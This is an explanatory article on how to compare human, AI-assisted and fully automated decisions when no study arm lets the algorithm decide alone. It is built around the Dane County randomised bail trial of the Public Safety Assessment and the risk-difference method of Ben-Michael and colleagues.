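# Comparing human, AI-assisted and fully automated decisions when no study arm lets the AI decide alone

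## What is being compared, and what makes one way of deciding better?

An institution can make decisions about people in three ways. In a human-alone system, a person decides unaided. In a human-with-AI system, a person sees an algorithm's recommendation and then decides. In an AI-alone system, the institution carries out the algorithm's recommendation. Experiments usually compare the first two systems and seldom test the third, often because the law requires a person to make the final decision. Without an AI-alone arm, an experiment provides no direct evidence of how full automation would have turned out.

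In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) showed that experiments without an AI-alone arm (an arm is a group of cases that a study handles in the same way) still provide a good deal of indirect evidence. The pattern of agreement between human and algorithm limits the difference in their performance to an interval, and sometimes the whole interval lies on one side of zero. They use "AI" for any data-driven algorithm, and the one in their main example is a points table that a clerk could work out by hand.

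### A bail hearing in Dane County

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* and the Associated Press (2019) both describe a May 2018 hearing before a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. His lawyer and the prosecutor argued over whether he should have to post cash bail. The commissioner thought it "a close call", ordered release without payment, and said he would go along with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for arrestees.

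That was a human-with-AI decision. The human-alone decision is what the same commissioner would have ordered without seeing the score, which in a close case might well have been cash bail. An AI-alone system would have released the man based on the score, regardless of what the lawyers said.

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, sat in on several of these sessions. A hearing typically took three to seven minutes. The commissioner, whom the later papers call the "judge", chose mainly between two orders. A signature bond names a sum of money, but the arrestee deposits nothing, and the county rarely tried to collect it afterwards. Cash bail requires a deposit before release, and a high amount can keep someone in jail until the case ends. Neither order fully determines whether someone stays in jail, because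 some people pay their cash bail and leave, while some with signature bonds are held at the request of immigration or other authorities. In classification terms, cash bail is the positive decision and a signature bond the negative one, much as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Below, "restrict" means ordering cash bail and "release" means ordering a signature bond.

### From points to a recommendation

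Researchers funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, built the PSA from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA uses nine factors covering age, the current charge, and any record of convictions, pending charges and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity.

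The PSA itself makes no recommendation. A second set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, which each jurisdiction writes for itself, converts the scores into one. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes the Dane County version, reduced to the choice between signature bond and cash bail. The recommendation is cash bail if the violence flag is on, the charge is one of several serious violent offences, or another jurisdiction has extradited the defendant. Otherwise, it is cash bail when either of the two six-point scores reaches 5, and a signature bond when both are lower.

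An imaginary 30-year-old arrestee is charged with a non-violent offence and has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction, no past sentence to incarceration, and one missed court date in the past two years. For failure to appear, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed date 2, and these 4 points convert to a score of 4. For new criminal activity, they add 3, 1 and 1, and these 5 points also convert to a score of 4. Because both scores are below 5, the recommendation is a signature bond. A second missed date in those two years would raise the failure-to-appear points to 6 and the score to 5, changing the recommendation to cash bail. The comparison with an AI-alone system depends on this rule being deterministic, because anyone with the nine factors and the charge details can then compute the recommendation for any case, even one in which the judge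 never saw it.

### The trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran a randomised trial in the county. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered the cases in sequence as they came in, and nobody else knew which numbers were pending. If the last digit was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. If it was odd, the judge received no printout, and the software blocked staff from producing one. The judge still had the police affidavit, the lawyers' statements and a computer for looking up court records.

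Because the trial randomised cases rather than people, someone who was arrested again could get an odd case number after an even one, and the judge might remember the earlier printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore kept only each person's first arrest in the Dane County study period, which left 1,891 cases from the first year, 943 without the printout and 948 with it. In a sister trial in Utah, which *Triage Score* (2026) analyses, each defendant stayed in the same arm for every arrest.

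The labels "human-alone" and "human-with-AI" slightly simplify what happened in the courtroom. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases. He told Greiner and colleagues that he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and the missed court dates behind it, and paid less attention to the framework's recommendation. The AI in "human-with-AI" is therefore the entire printout, including criminal history, while an AI-alone system would act only on the recommendation. Hanson also said that with practice he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. The human-alone arm therefore consists of decisions made without a printout by a judge who has handled many, and these may differ from the decisions of a judge who has never seen one.

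### Notation

For each case, let A be the algorithm's recommendation and Z the study arm, with Z = 1 if the judge receives the recommendation and Z = 0 if not. D(1) is the decision the judge would make with the recommendation, and D(0) is the decision without it. A, D(1) and D(0) each equal 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. Every case has both a D(1) and a D(0), but the judge makes only the one for the case's arm. The three systems are D(0) for human-alone, D(1) for human-with-AI and A for AI-alone.

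Let Y(0), the baseline outcome, be 1 if the outcome under a signature bond would be bad and 0 otherwise. The 0 in Y(0) refers to the decision, not to the study arm as in D(0). The bad outcome can be a missed court date, new criminal activity or new violent criminal activity. Ben-Michael and colleagues report mainly on new criminal activity. In the Dane County records, this means a new booking, arrest or citation before the case ends, on a charge that could lead to incarceration.

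Writing Y(0) without a label for the study arm assumes that the printout affects what the arrestee does later only by changing the judge's bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blinding, since it holds if the arrestee does not know whether the judge had a recommendation, and they write that the experiment's design guarantees it. That claim seems too strong, because by Greiner and colleagues' account the commissioner ordinarily mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, with the arrestee in the room. Supervision is perhaps a bigger problem. When a commissioner referred someone to the county's pretrial services office without setting a supervision level, the office applied the framework's level in even-numbered cases and used its own judgement in odd-numbered ones. Closer supervision could plausibly change whether a person turns up in court, whatever the bail order.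 Any effect that bypasses the bail decision is probably small, because Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found no significant difference between the arms in missed hearings or new arrests, though opposing effects could also produce that result.

### Right and wrong decisions

A decision counts as right if it matches the baseline outcome, meaning a signature bond for someone who would stay out of trouble on one and cash bail for someone who would not. If D* is the decision under any of the three systems, D* and the baseline outcome can combine in four ways, which make up the confusion table.

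| Baseline outcome | Signature bond (D* = 0) | Cash bail (D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No bad outcome, Y(0) = 0 | True negative, cost 0 | False positive, cost ℓ |
| Bad outcome, Y(0) = 1 | False negative, cost 1 | True positive, cost 0 |

A false negative is a release that ends badly, and a false positive is a needless restriction. The false negative proportion and the false positive proportion are each error's share of *all* cases. The more familiar false negative rate is a share of only the people with a bad outcome, and the false positive rate is a share of only the people without one.

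The two mistakes need not weigh the same. The loss ratio ℓ is the cost of one false positive when one false negative costs 1. A county that thinks a needless cash bail half as bad as a release followed by a new arrest would set ℓ = 0.5. The risk of a system is its average cost per case:

R(ℓ; D*) = Pr(Y(0) = 1, D* = 0) + ℓ × Pr(Y(0) = 0, D* = 1)

Risk is the false negative proportion plus ℓ times the false positive proportion. When ℓ = 1, risk is the share of decisions that are wrong. One system is better than another if its risk is lower. The risk difference is one system's risk minus the other's.

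Which system is better can depend on ℓ, the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. Suppose one system has a false negative proportion of 10 per cent and a false positive proportion of 20 per cent, and a second system has 20 and 8 per cent. With ℓ = 1, the risks are 0.30 and 0.28, so the second system is better. With ℓ = 0.5, they are 0.20 and 0.24, so the first is better. An experiment cannot determine ℓ, because it depends on how much a community minds each mistake.

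This measure reflects how well decisions predict behaviour more than how they change it. Someone who would be rearrested with or without cash bail counts as a true positive when the judge imposes it, even though the bail did not prevent the rearrest. Such people may be common, since Danser and colleagues estimated that only about five per cent of arrestees in Dane County would behave badly under one bail order and not under another. A measure that used outcomes under both a signature bond and cash bail would account for this, but Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that it generally needs stronger assumptions. They accept the simpler measure for that reason and because the PSA is meant to predict behaviour on release.

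### The outcomes that a decision hides

Once a judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe the baseline outcome, which is what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. This is usually called the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a "label", or known baseline outcome. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as arising from data produced by the same decision system that evaluators hope to improve.

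The records include some outcomes for restricted people, because many of them leave jail at some point. Of the 481 arrestees with cash bail in the data that Imai and colleagues analysed, 110 had new criminal activity, compared with 413 of the 1,410 with signature bonds. But the 110 are outcomes under cash bail, so they do not show how many of the 481 would have been arrested again on a signature bond. We also cannot assume that the 481 would have had the same rate as the 1,410, because the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond partly on information missing from the data set, such as a detail in the affidavit or a remark from the defence lawyer.

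An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see which outcomes are missing. Each arm has 1,000 cases, and the counts represent exact shares of an unlimited supply of cases, so chance plays no role. The split of decisions resembles the real one. The preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives shares of 54, 21, 9 and 16 per cent in the human-alone arm.

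| AI recommendation and human decision | Human-alone arm: cases | Human-alone arm: bad outcomes | Human-with-AI arm: cases | Human-with-AI arm: bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 550 | 100 | 560 | 125 |
| AI restricts, human releases | 200 | 50 | 190 | 40 |
| AI releases, human restricts | 90 | hidden | 80 | hidden |
| Both restrict | 160 | hidden | 170 | hidden |
| All cases | 1,000 | | 1,000 | |

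The four case counts in each arm form an agreement table that compares AI recommendations with human decisions. The algorithm recommends restriction in 360 cases in each arm, as expected, because the recommendation does not depend on whether the judge sees it. The 200 cases in the second row of the human-alone arm are observed disagreements, in which the human released people against the recommendation, and 50 of these people had a bad outcome. The 90 cases in the third row are unobserved disagreements. The human restricted these people but an AI-alone system would have released them, and it is unknown how many would then have had a bad outcome.

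Some quantities are still point-identified, which means that unlimited data and the stated assumptions fix them at a single value. The false negative proportion of the human-alone system is one of them. It is 15 per cent, because 150 of the 1,000 cases in the human-alone arm were releases that ended badly. The same system's false positive proportion is not point-identified from that arm alone. The human restricted 250 people, and anywhere from none to all of them might have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, so the proportion lies somewhere between 0 and 25 per cent.

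The ends of such an interval are called bounds. The width of the interval from 0 to 25 per cent comes from outcomes that nobody could record, so a larger sample would not shrink it as it would the margin of error in an opinion poll. Bounds are sharp if they give the shortest interval that the data and the stated assumptions allow. A second arm or a further assumption may shorten the interval, and then the old bounds are still true but no longer sharp. If the entire interval for the risk difference between two systems lies above zero, or below it, the bounds are enough to choose between them at that value of ℓ.

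## Why would a study have no arm in which the AI decides alone?

The Dane County trial could in principle have had a third arm, in which a clerk carried out the algorithm's recommendation and the commissioner had no say. In the invented example above, for every 1,000 cases in that arm, the county would have released 90 people whom the judge would have restricted, and demanded cash bail from 200 whom the judge would have released. Researchers would have seen how those 90 people behaved on a signature bond, which they could not observe in any other arm. That is a lot of overruled decisions for fairly little information, so it isn't surprising that courts and hospitals seldom agree to such an arm. Their reasons for refusing vary, and some are more likely than others to go away.

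### Legal limits

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, but a draft compromise among the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The wider GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026). A European bank could perhaps run an AI-alone arm on loan applicants who had given explicit consent. But people who consent may well differ from people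 who don't, and the result would hold only for those who consent.

Researchers also cite the EU's AI Act, with less justification. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to disregard or override an output. This is weaker than requiring a person to make every decision. The duty is also not yet in force. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, the date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and human oversight is among the postponed duties (Holistic AI, *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*). For AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Article 14 may already have made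 some institutions cautious, but it cannot yet have required anyone to drop an AI-alone arm.

A Wisconsin case comes closer to the Dane County trial. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation partly because of his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other, independent reasons for it. Under the ruling, a sentencing court may consider a risk score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, and the court must explain which other factors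 support the sentence.

In an AI-alone arm, the recommendation is the determinative factor by design. *Loomis* does not strictly settle whether Dane County could have run such an arm. The case concerns sentencing rather than bail, and part of the complaint was that the company kept the COMPAS formula secret, whereas anyone can work out a PSA score by hand. But the justices also worried that letting a score built from group data decide the case would deny the defendant an individualised sentence. That worry doesn't depend on secrecy, so a defence lawyer could raise it about automated bail.

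### Accountability, and tools bought as advice

Professional ethics may rule out such an arm even where the law allows it. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. The essay raises the possibility that physician supervision sometimes makes the result less accurate, because clinicians can misjudge when to trust a model.

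Two arguments support the College's position, and this objection affects them differently. The first is that somebody must answer for harm to a patient, and software cannot. This would hold even if the software made fewer mistakes than any physician. The second is that a physician will catch the software's mistakes. This is an empirical claim, and testing it requires knowing how the software would have done without the physician. An ethics committee that refuses an AI-alone arm because automation is unsafe is therefore partly assuming what that arm would test, though its reluctance to experiment on patients is understandable.

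Researchers with results that favour AI tend to be cautious too. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study, published that April, in which a language model outperformed physicians. None of those involved thought the findings supported replacing doctors. The results make a case for prospective trials of how the technology affects care, but a commentator from outside the study told NPR that such trials are very challenging to design.

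An institution may also have adopted an algorithm purely as advice. *Loomis* records that, before the justices ruled, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections warned in its reports to sentencing judges that risk scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The department expected its own staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool does not take into account, and the maker's guide encouraged staff to override it. The PSA's developers likewise designed it to assist judges, and the Dane County trial randomised only whether the judge received it. Ben-Michael and colleagues present this design as an advantage because an institution can take part even if, "for legal or other reasons", a human must make the final decision.

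### Algorithms newer than the data

Sometimes a study could not have included an arm in which the AI decides alone, even with permission, because the algorithm did not exist when the study took place. After evaluating the PSA, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave its inputs for the same arrestees, whose cases began in 2017 and 2018, to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They asked it to recommend cash bail or release for each arrestee, and set it to give the same answer every time it received the same prompt.

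A bail trial has to wait for cases to close and for new arrests to appear in the records, and developers now replace their models much faster than that. This reason is likely to outlast the others. Even if a county agreed to an AI-alone arm, the arm would test only one algorithm, not its replacement. It is therefore useful to have a method that can evaluate any algorithm, old or new, as long as someone can compute what the algorithm would have recommended in each past case.

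### When the AI-alone result is free

Many studies don't need an arm in which the AI decides alone, because researchers can work out how well it would do from data they already have. Suppose a hospital has 500 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. Researchers can run a classifier on all 500 and compare its answers with the biopsies. Each lesion was malignant or benign before anyone looked at the photograph, and no decision in the study can change or conceal that. Counting the classifier's false positives and false negatives therefore gives its risk for any loss ratio.

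Test vignettes, which are written case descriptions with an agreed answer, work in much the same way. Graders mark the AI's answers along with the physicians'. The marking scheme is a slightly less objective standard than a biopsy, because a panel of experts wrote it and a high score means agreement with that panel.

In bail, the AI's recommendations are just as easy to produce, but researchers can't check all of them against real outcomes, because which outcomes they observe depends on the decisions made. This is the problem of selective labels. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, and an employer never sees the work of a candidate it rejected. A physician who treats a patient cannot also observe how that patient would have done untreated. Researchers could recover some of these outcomes by randomising the decision in cases where human and algorithm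 disagree, but the algorithm's decision would again override a person's in some of those cases.

Medicine includes both kinds of case. The study that NPR described included a comparison of second opinions from physicians and from the AI on randomly selected emergency-room patients, according to the abstract that Medical Brief reprints. Although these were real patients, the AI-alone result was easy to obtain because the disease someone has does not depend on who gives the second opinion. Whether the patients would have fared better if the hospital had acted on the AI's diagnosis is harder to determine, since treatment changes what happens next.

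### Studies with all three conditions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of three-way comparisons. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so its results describe AI systems that are now old. It included only papers that reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. This rule excludes trials like Dane County's, which did not measure how the algorithm performed alone. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and they contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

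The effect size was Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. Humans working with AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better by itself, the human or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as a judge does, the second comparison gave −0.27. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, which would inflate the 0.64. The −0.23 may be slightly too pessimistic, because the better of two measured averages tends to be partly lucky, which makes the baseline too high.

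One of the included papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows what an experiment misses without an AI-alone result. People identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent of the time with an AI's help. A study with only those two arms would have shown a gain of 14 points. But the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so the people made its answers worse. In a second task, identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. The experimenters had kept the AI's accuracy the same across tasks, which is only possible if the correct answers are known beforehand.

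The same pattern appears across the whole collection. Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the human was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the algorithm. That seems plausible, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

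More recent three-way studies often have physicians work through vignettes with a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of diagnosis in which 50 physicians had median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the model-only comparison was exploratory. A 2025 trial tested treatment decisions, such as when to stop blood thinners before surgery. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making but don't replace it* describes its three groups: 46 physicians with a chatbot, 46 with ordinary online resources, and the chatbot alone. All three answered the same five cases, based on de-identified real patients, and a panel of physicians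 graded the answers. Access to the chatbot, GPT-4, raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. Once a patient is treated, it is normally impossible to observe what a different decision would have led to, but here the graders scored written answers and no patient received the treatment.

In another trial, 70 clinicians used a system in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, after which the AI wrote a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports the scores:

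| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician after seeing the AI's opinion | 85% |
| Clinician first, then the AI's opinion | 82% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone had the highest average, but it did not differ significantly from the two assisted groups. The trial is good evidence that the AI helped these clinicians, but it doesn't show whether clinicians using the AI did better or worse than the AI alone.

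Fact-checking is another task where the truth does not depend on anyone's verdict. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared ways of dividing the work between people and AI. They found that automating some cases and leaving the rest to people captured nearly all the benefit, and that also showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible amount.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 medical vignettes. Groups of humans and AI models together were more accurate than either kind alone, because humans and AI made different errors that cancelled out. This result does not contradict the meta-analysis, because the study pooled diagnoses from several sources rather than showing one physician the AI's answer and letting the physician decide.

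### What the available evidence leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence comparing human, AI-assisted and fully automated decisions comes from tasks where the correct answer is easy to establish. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks researchers choose may not be representative of how people use AI outside the laboratory. For bail, lending or hiring, the problem is worse than an ordinary lack of variety, because the correct answer is hard to establish, which makes an AI-alone result hard to obtain.

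Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that compared assisted with unassisted decisions. Of these, 206 took place in a laboratory or used vignettes, and only 68 were in real settings. An AI tool did the searching and first sorting, but a human reviewer checked its work and corrected the setting in only six cases, so the split is probably about right. The review excluded studies of AI deciding alone and did not count how many trials also reported an AI-alone score. Field studies probably make up an even smaller share of three-way comparisons, because real decisions are the most likely to prevent outcomes from being observed.

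Laboratory tasks differ from a bail hearing in ways that could change which system performs best. In a vignette study, the physician and the AI usually read the same text, but the judge in Dane County had a police affidavit and heard both lawyers, while the PSA used nine factors. An AI that outperforms physicians on written cases has therefore not been tested against a person with more information about the case.

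Most participants in the experiments are also new to working with the AI they are given. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback, although the researchers had the correct answers. In the conditions with feedback, the combination scored slightly above the better of human and AI (*g* = 0.12), and in those without it, slightly below (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative. Still, a commissioner who has seen hundreds of PSA printouts has much more experience with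 the tool than a participant gets in a half-hour session. The commissioner also lacks the clear feedback that a laboratory could provide, because the outcomes that bail hides from researchers are hidden from judges too.

According to the meta-analysis, it makes sense to combine the human and the AI if the human is better, but if the AI is better, adding the human may make decisions worse. To apply this rule to bail, a county would have to know whether its judges or its algorithm make better decisions, and the missing arm would have provided that comparison.

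## Why can human decisions with and without the AI be compared exactly?

The trial's two arms are enough to show whether a judge decides better with the printout than without it. Cash bail hides baseline outcomes in both arms, so neither system's risk is known. But Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that subtracting one risk from the other cancels the hidden outcomes.

### Two unknown risks

In the invented data, the false negative proportion is 15 per cent for the human-alone system and 16.5 per cent for the human-with-AI system. The number of false positives among the 250 restricted people in each arm is unknown.

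Each arm's results slightly narrow the possible range of false positives in the other. Among the people the AI would have released, the human-with-AI arm recorded 125 bad outcomes and the human-alone arm recorded 100. Randomisation makes the two arms alike, so at least 25 of the people restricted in the human-alone arm would have had a bad outcome on a signature bond. The human-alone arm therefore has between 0 and 225 false positives. By the same reasoning, the human-with-AI arm has between 15 and 240.

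With ℓ = 1, the human-alone risk is therefore between 15 and 37.5 per cent, and the human-with-AI risk is between 18 and 40.5 per cent. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, gives a general formula for these sharp bounds. The human-with-AI risk is exactly 3 percentage points higher than the human-alone risk, but the intervals alone don't show this because they overlap almost entirely.

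### How the unknown part cancels

We call a case harmless if the person would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so that Y(0) = 0. The number of harmless cases per 1,000, H, is unknown, but it is the same in both arms because the printouts are assigned at random, regardless of how an arrestee would behave.

The judge either releases a harmless person, which is a true negative, or restricts them, which is a false positive, so true negatives and false positives add up to H in each arm. If the judge releases 15 fewer harmless people in one arm than in the other, the judge must restrict 15 more harmless people in that arm.

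| Per 1,000 cases | Human-alone | Human-with-AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad releases (false negatives) | 150 | 165 | +15 |
| Harmless releases (true negatives) | 600 | 585 | −15 |
| Needless restrictions (false positives) | H − 600 | H − 585 | +15 |

Subtracting removes H from the last row. The printout adds 15 false negatives and 15 false positives per 1,000 cases, which increases the loss by 15 + 15ℓ. With ℓ = 1, the increase is 30 per 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

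Theorem 1 of Ben-Michael and colleagues states this in general. If D is the decision the judge actually made and Y the outcome on record, then

R(ℓ; D(1)) − R(ℓ; D(0)) = [Pr(Y = 1, D = 0 | Z = 1) − Pr(Y = 1, D = 0 | Z = 0)] − ℓ × [Pr(Y = 0, D = 0 | Z = 1) − Pr(Y = 0, D = 0 | Z = 0)]

The first bracket is the change in bad releases and the second is the change in harmless releases. Every term has D = 0, so the formula uses only people whom the judge released, and for them the recorded outcome is the baseline outcome. The sign before ℓ is negative because more harmless releases mean fewer false positives. One line of the derivation in the journal version mistakenly equates the change in false positives with the change in true negatives, without reversing the sign, but the theorem below it is correct.

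### A score for each case

The same result can be computed case by case. Give each case the score

W = Y(1 − D) − ℓ(1 − Y)(1 − D)

A release that ends badly scores 1, a harmless release scores −ℓ, and cash bail scores 0 whatever happens afterwards. The difference between the arms' average scores is the risk difference. In the invented data with ℓ = 1, the average is (150 − 600)/1,000 = −0.45 for the human alone and (165 − 585)/1,000 = −0.42 for the human with AI, so the difference is again 0.03.

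An average of −0.45 is not a risk, since a risk cannot be negative. To get the risk, we would have to add ℓ times the share of harmless cases, which is unknown. But that amount is the same in both arms, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

Ben-Michael and colleagues refine the simple subtraction by using each arrestee's age, sex, race, criminal history and PSA scores to predict the judge's decision and the outcome. This removes some of the chance difference between the arms. Because the probability of getting a printout is known to be one half, poor predictions mainly make the estimate less precise and don't make it systematically wrong.

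The method can also include a cost for correct decisions, such as the expense of holding someone who would have been arrested again. The supplement shows that the difference is still point-identified, because true positives and false negatives also add up to a fixed total.

The unknown number H does not cancel in every common measure of accuracy. The false positive rate divides false positives by H, so H stays in the denominator. In the invented data, H is between 600 and 825, so the printout certainly raises the false positive rate, but the increase could be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

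### What the cancellation depends on

Randomisation is essential because the argument holds only if H is the same in both groups. A before-and-after study cannot ensure this, since the people arrested in one year may differ from those arrested in the next, and counties often adopt the PSA along with other reforms. The supplement describes three unpublished before-and-after studies and a fourth study of the PSA, and their results conflict. Two found that release without payment rose, by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no corresponding change in missed court dates or new criminal activity. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30 to 24 per cent and new criminal activity from 20 to 15 per cent. The fourth found that missed court dates rose in the longer term.

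The printout must also not affect the baseline outcomes, which is the single-blinding assumption. Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) mentions that defendants learned in custody that they were part of the study. This is harmless if defendants in both arms were told the same thing. Supervision is a more serious problem because, according to the research organisation MDRC (2023), the county's pretrial caseworkers had access to the scores only in the printout arm.

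Suppose that, in the invented data, caseworkers used the scores to supervise some people more closely, and that this prevented 10 bad outcomes among the people released in the human-with-AI arm. The records would then show 155 bad releases instead of 165, and 595 harmless ones instead of 585. The estimated risk difference would shrink from 3 points to 1, even though the judge's decisions were the same. Each prevented outcome counts twice when ℓ = 1, once as a bad release avoided and once as a harmless release gained.

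### What the printout changed in Dane County

In the real data, which cover 1,891 first arrests, the judge paid some attention to the printout. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the increase at about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. The increase was clearest for white and for male arrestees.

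The judge imposed cash bail about as often with the printout (25.6 per cent of arrestees) as without it (25.2 per cent), but followed the algorithm's recommendations more often with the printout. When the algorithm recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52 per cent of cases with the printout and 43 per cent without. When the algorithm recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 11 per cent of cases with the printout and 15 per cent without.

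W measures whether these were the right people, and the trial found no significant change in it. With ℓ = 1, the judge's misclassification rate was about the same with and without the printout, and neither false negatives nor false positives changed significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in the preprint that this held for new criminal activity, new violent criminal activity and missed court dates. They also looked separately at cases where the algorithm recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release, and found no significant evidence that the printout made the judge better at knowing when to override the recommendation.

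The printout may help with some arrestees and hurt with others. To check, they searched for the best rule for when to show it, based on the PSA's three scores. The rule they found shows the printout only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two scales. It lowers the misclassification rate by an estimated 1 percentage point compared with never showing the printout. That estimate probably overstates the improvement, because it comes from the same cases they used to choose the rule.

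### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

The finding of no significant change is weaker than it sounds. The supplement includes a power analysis, which calculates how often a trial of a given size would detect a true effect. It uses the standard error of 3.6 percentage points from the Dane County data.

| Number of cases | 1-point difference | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference |
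|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% | 11% | 30% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 17% | 53% | 86% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 30% | 82% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 62% | 99% | 100% |

With about 2,000 cases, close to the actual number, a trial would very probably detect a 10-point change in the misclassification rate but would miss a 5-point change more than two-thirds of the time. By the same formula, a trial would need about 7,700 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point change. The score W is noisy because most of its variation comes from whether arrestees get into trouble, which the printout does little to change.

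A 10-point effect was unlikely. If the printout only ever moved the judge towards the recommendation, it changed about 5.6 per cent of decisions, so the misclassification rate could not have changed by more than 5.6 points, even if every change had corrected a mistake. The trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. If two thirds of the changes had corrected mistakes and one third had introduced them, the rate would have fallen by about 2 points, and the trial had about an 8 per cent chance of detecting that. The printout may have changed more decisions if it sometimes pushed the judge away from the recommendation, but probably not enough to produce a net effect of 10 points.

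Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates "relatively precise" and conclude in their abstract that the recommendations do not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. The data rule out a large effect, but not a useful improvement of two or three points or an equally large deterioration.

### The final report

The analysis of 1,891 first arrests covers about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial and is presented as an illustration of the method. It uses the same first year of hearings as the interim report, in which Greiner and colleagues counted 2,262 arrests, including repeat arrests, and followed each case for one year. In January 2024, Danser and colleagues summarised the final results for all 30 months of the trial, with two years of follow-up.

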